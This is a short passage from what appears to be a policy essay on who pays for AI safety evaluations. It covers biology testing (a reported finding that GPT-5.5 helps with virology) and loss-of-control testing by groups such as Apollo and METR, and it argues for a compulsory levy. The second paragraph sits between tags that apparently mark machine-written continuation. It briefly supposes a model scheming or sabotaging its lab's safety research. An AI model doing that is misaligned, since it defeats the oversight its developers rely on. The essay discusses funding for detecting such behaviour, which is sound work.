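Biology has capable private evaluators but far fewer customers. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 could help with practical virology problems at an above-expert level (Transformer). A drug company might pay to learn that a model is good at virology but would have little interest in whether the model helps terrorists. Public contracts and donations can fund written tests and laboratory studies at organisations like SecureBio. Governments would have to handle the test questions that are too dangerous to share, but could have private specialists with security clearances write some of them.

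Private organisations lead in testing for loss of control, but the market for it is small. Companies will buy tools that stop a coding agent from deleting files or leaking passwords, and Apollo's monitoring product may help pay for expertise in scheming. Few of those customers would pay to learn whether a laboratory's next model might sabotage its own safety research. Tests for loss of control also need the deepest access, and nobody can yet prove to a buyer that they work. Donors support a large effort at METR anyway, but if they lost interest, no obvious private customer would replace them. A compulsory levy could therefore make the most difference in this area.
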